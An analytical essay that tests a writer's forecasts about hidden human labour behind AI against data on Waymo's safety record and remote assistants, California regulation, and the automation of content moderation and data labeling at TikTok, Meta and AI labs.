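The freeway part went out of date within weeks, when Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), a year later the company was operating in 13 areas and had allowed freeway driving in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

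Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers the company considers statistically comparable, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo made these calculations itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check at least the crash data for its own cars.

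McNeil's objection about chosen districts is weaker than it seems, because Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Staying off freeways did not obviously give Waymo an advantage either. Human drivers crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including their freeway miles would have made the humans look better.

Weather is a stronger point, and McNeil's own rides in Chandler illustrate it better than her essay does. If people drive the cars whenever it rains, those miles don't count as fully autonomous, and the autonomous record will overrepresent dry days. It is unclear how often this still happens, and a great many rainy days would have to be missing to explain a gap of 82 percent.

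The figures are weakest on deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* calls the early data promising and objects mainly to enthusiasts who extrapolate from it to predict that traffic deaths will nearly disappear. The record also covers the cars and their remote helpers together, so it can't establish how safe the software would be without human help.

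Waymo has since had trouble on freeways. The company stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after incidents around construction zones, and began bringing it back in late July. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several had driven into an active construction closure, and one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued to provide over half a million rides a week on other roads.

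McNeil had a point that the early record came from a limited set of roads and that harder roads would expose new failures. She was wrong if she meant that easy routes explain most of the difference in injuries. The freeway ban followed dangerous behavior, which a crash rate can miss, but it does not invalidate the results from city streets.

### New rules in California

California adopted its first rules for remote assistants on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists licensing and training standards for remote assistants and remote drivers, and a requirement to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds. Both must have a valid driver's license. The department has confirmed to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation that a foreign license is acceptable, so Waymo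 can keep its agents in the Philippines.

Another law, Senate Bill 1246, goes somewhat further. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes an earlier version that set requirements for remote assistants as well as remote drivers. According to Cortese's summary of the version the legislature passed, remote drivers must work in the United States and hold an American license, and companies must give emergency crews a contact who can come to the scene. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that these duties begin in 2028 and that a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes can be fined up to $10,000.

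If the law's location rule covers only remote drivers, it will not apply to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because they give advice rather than drive. The staff who can use the 2 mph tool are already in the United States.

The April rules also change what the public can learn. Companies no longer have to report each time the autonomous system disengages during testing. Instead, they must report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely, and how long it sat there. The reports will not cover the ordinary questions that agents answer all day, which Markey asked about.

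## Do the hidden jobs disappear as AI improves?

Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to, so its remote agents may be helping to eliminate their own jobs. McNeil expects content moderators to last longer. In 2023 she predicted that Facebook and Google would always keep "some humans" on the job because, she told Pioneer Works, AI would probably never be reliable enough to remove material such as images of child abuse. She thought it could do "a little bit", but that its mistakes would cost the companies too much.

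The jobs could last even if McNeil is wrong about the technology. A company might keep moderators after its software became better than they were at the work, because a law required it or because someone had to be accountable for the decisions.

Technology companies tend to present this work as temporary. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI wherever this consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on the outside firms that supply moderators. It said people would still play a key role in tasks such as handling appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

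In McNeil's 2025 essay for the New York Review of Architecture, Alex Rivera makes a point that is hard to reconcile with her forecast. Rivera directed *Sleep Dealer* (2008), a film about workers in Tijuana who control robots in the United States to pick oranges, drive cabs and mind children without crossing the border. He told McNeil that real companies have gone further than his film, because they record what remote workers do and can use the recordings to train the software that replaces them. He had never imagined workers caught in a "training exercise to de-employ themselves". If he is right, some hidden workers are helping to eliminate their own jobs.

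### How software and people share moderation

When someone uploads a video, software scans it. To detect known images of child abuse, the software mostly computes a kind of fingerprint from the file and compares it with fingerprints of images that people have already identified. For most other material, a model estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The software removes or restricts posts it flags with high confidence and sends uncertain ones to a person. People also decide some of the cases raised by users' reports and appeals.

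The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) that moderators' decisions often also help train the software, so Rivera's point applies to ordinary office work too.

Suppose a platform removes any post that its model rates at least 95 percent likely to break the rules, ignores those under 20 percent, and has people check the rest. A better model would leave fewer posts for people to check. But a manager could also reduce human work without improving the model, by lowering the removal threshold to 80 percent and accepting more wrongful removals.

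### TikTok's moderators in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report on their moderation every six months. They must describe their moderation teams and give error rates for their software, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. It had 3,738 moderators covering the region, down from 6,354 two years earlier (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). The decline has paused for now, with 64 more moderators than in late 2025.

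The automated share of removals is a poor guide to how much human work remains. The 5.9 percent of removals that weren't automated comes to about 6.1 million in six months, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day, but moderators also review posts that they leave up, check the software's decisions and handle appeals. The Danish center counts about 2.5 million complaints a month from TikTok's EU users in the second half of 2025, though software may settle many of them.

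It also leaves out growth. If 10 percent of 1 million posts need review, people review 100,000. If better software cuts that share to 1 percent but the number of posts rises to 20 million, people review 200,000. Such growth is one way Gray and Suri's last-mile paradox could keep people employed.

At TikTok in Europe, the number of moderators has fallen even as the number of users has grown. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives 5,807 moderators and 159.1 million monthly users for late 2024. By mid-2026, TikTok had 19 percent more users and 36 percent fewer moderators.

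### Meta's plan to automate review

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report that AI already did half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted it to do 90 percent by the end of the year. The headline is overstated, because the target is a share of the workload, and only for certain formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Even so, if people's share fell from 50 percent to 10, the amount of material under review would have to grow fivefold to keep them all busy.

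Meta mainly argues that its AI systems moderate content better than people do. In March it said its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. By November it claimed a smaller advantage across violations in general. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations.

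Meta employees described the situation differently to *The Guardian*, citing "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds, and software that misses nuance, particularly outside English. Users who lose a post or an account unfairly also find it harder to reach anyone who can help. Both descriptions could be true, since software that beats people on average could still do worse than them in Estonian, and Meta could have cut the staff who fix the software's errors faster than it reduced those errors.

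*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is worrying, but it may be because more people had heard of the group and written to it. The count also does not separate AI decisions from human ones.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1 percent of the content on Facebook and Instagram. That is a share of everything people posted in a quarter, hundreds of billions of items, so Meta could still have made more than 100 million mistakes.

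Outsiders cannot easily check such numbers. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' EU reports for late 2025 with the EU's database of individual decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook also reported that its software was right 96 percent of the time when it flagged something but found only 52 percent of what it should have. YouTube's figure for the share found was 0.15 percent for users' videos, which suggests that the platforms are not all measuring the same thing. The database mostly supported TikTok's claim about automation, showing 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated.

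### Why companies are cutting moderators

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company said automated detection already accounted for over 97 percent of the videos it removed. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, replied that people protect the public from what automation misses. The announcement came about a week before a vote on union recognition, and some moderators have accused TikTok of union-busting, which it denies.

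Better AI explains only part of the decline. Layoffs have also hit hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain, but the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). A job that moves from Barcelona to a cheaper city still exists, though the person doing it may be less visible to European users.

Companies can also need fewer moderators because they relax their rules, whether or not their software improves. The Danish center cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025, after relaxing its policies.

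### What the work does to moderators

Ouazar told Elton that the job meant watching pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Medical evidence on such work comes from a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta and its contractor Samasource. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were suing. In findings filed with the court in December 2024, he reported that 81 percent of those he assessed had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, in most cases at least a year after leaving the job.

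These moderators had volunteered for assessment and stood to gain from the case. Kanyanya had no comparison group and no record of their health before they took the job. His findings are good evidence that many of them were ill, but not of how much of the illness the work caused or how common such illness is among moderators who did not sue.

In 2024, the researcher Ruth Spence and her colleagues published a survey of 213 moderators. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be worse off. This pattern would be expected if the material causes harm, but the survey measured people only once, and distressed people may remember more of what they saw.

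If the work is this harmful, losing it to a machine is partly good news, but a moderator can be glad never to see another beheading and still have no way to pay the rent. Critics can therefore object both to the trauma human moderators suffer and to AI taking their jobs without contradicting themselves. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, relays the journalist Charles Arthur's complaint that critics make both objections. Meta says AI should take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare the remaining moderators, provided the software doesn't send them the worst cases.

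### Who trains the chatbots?

Data labeling has changed in a different way. To train a chatbot, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People also pick the better of two answers the model produces. A separate program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers as people would. If it gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). A two-point lead means a chance of about 88 percent. The chatbot then answers new questions, and training pushes it toward answers with high scores.

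A fairly small number of human choices can guide a lot of training. In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Labs soon found ways to train models with fewer human choices. Anthropic had a model judge whether answers were harmful, using a written list of principles. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by attempting math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. These methods replace many of the raters, but people still have to write the principles, or hard problems with reliable answers.

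Specialists increasingly do the hidden work behind AI. OpenAI had 262 doctors help write marking criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical advice it released in 2025. A model then did the marking. HealthBench only tests chatbots, but labs use similar checklists to train them.

Hiring shifted in the same direction. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 generalist labelers and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. A month later Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour, and $1.5 million a day in total. The hourly rate is more than 40 times Mechanical Turk's $2. But the daily total comes to about $50 per contractor, or 35 minutes' work, so many of them must have had little or no work on a typical day.

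The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) links to Orosz's earlier report that Meta had forced software engineers to label data before a round of layoffs. Meta may have needed labelers who could judge code, or it may just have had engineers to spare. In Nordic Labour Journal's *The invisible workforce behind AI's progress*, the researcher Lisa Reutter Larsen says the need for human labor in AI "continues to grow", but gives no figures.

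AI labs don't publish how many hours of labeling go into their models, so it is unclear whether the total is rising or falling. It is much clearer that the skills needed are changing. Someone like Joan, who spent years labeling pictures in Houston, can't easily start grading answers about cardiology.

### Was McNeil right about moderators?

McNeil was too pessimistic about the technology. Even in 2023, "a little bit" understated what it could do, since matching software had been finding known images of child abuse for more than a decade. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. More than 2 million of them concerned shared photos and videos, a volume that would be hard to handle without software.

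New images are harder to detect because there is no fingerprint to match. Dupré says her magazine, *Futurism*, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta failed to remove even after users reported them. This supports McNeil on her own example, though thin staffing or a badly written rule could have contributed as much as weak AI. Meta's 13 percent advantage over human reviewers is an average, so it doesn't show how well the software handles this kind of material, but it does make "never" hard to defend as a general claim about moderation.

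McNeil has been right about employment so far, partly for a reason she did not give. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known child abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before looking at the files. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Until this is settled, American companies have a reason to have a person look at such images, however good the software gets.

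But McNeil's forecast of "some humans" is modest, since it would come true even if TikTok kept only 50 of its 3,738 European moderators. On the larger question of whether hidden workers are a stopgap, companies are replacing them more successfully than she expected. TikTok has cut its European moderators by 41 percent in two years, and Meta is trying to shift most of its review work to software that its moderators probably helped to train. Even allowing for jobs that have moved elsewhere, Rivera's remark describes what is happening to moderators better than McNeil's forecast does.
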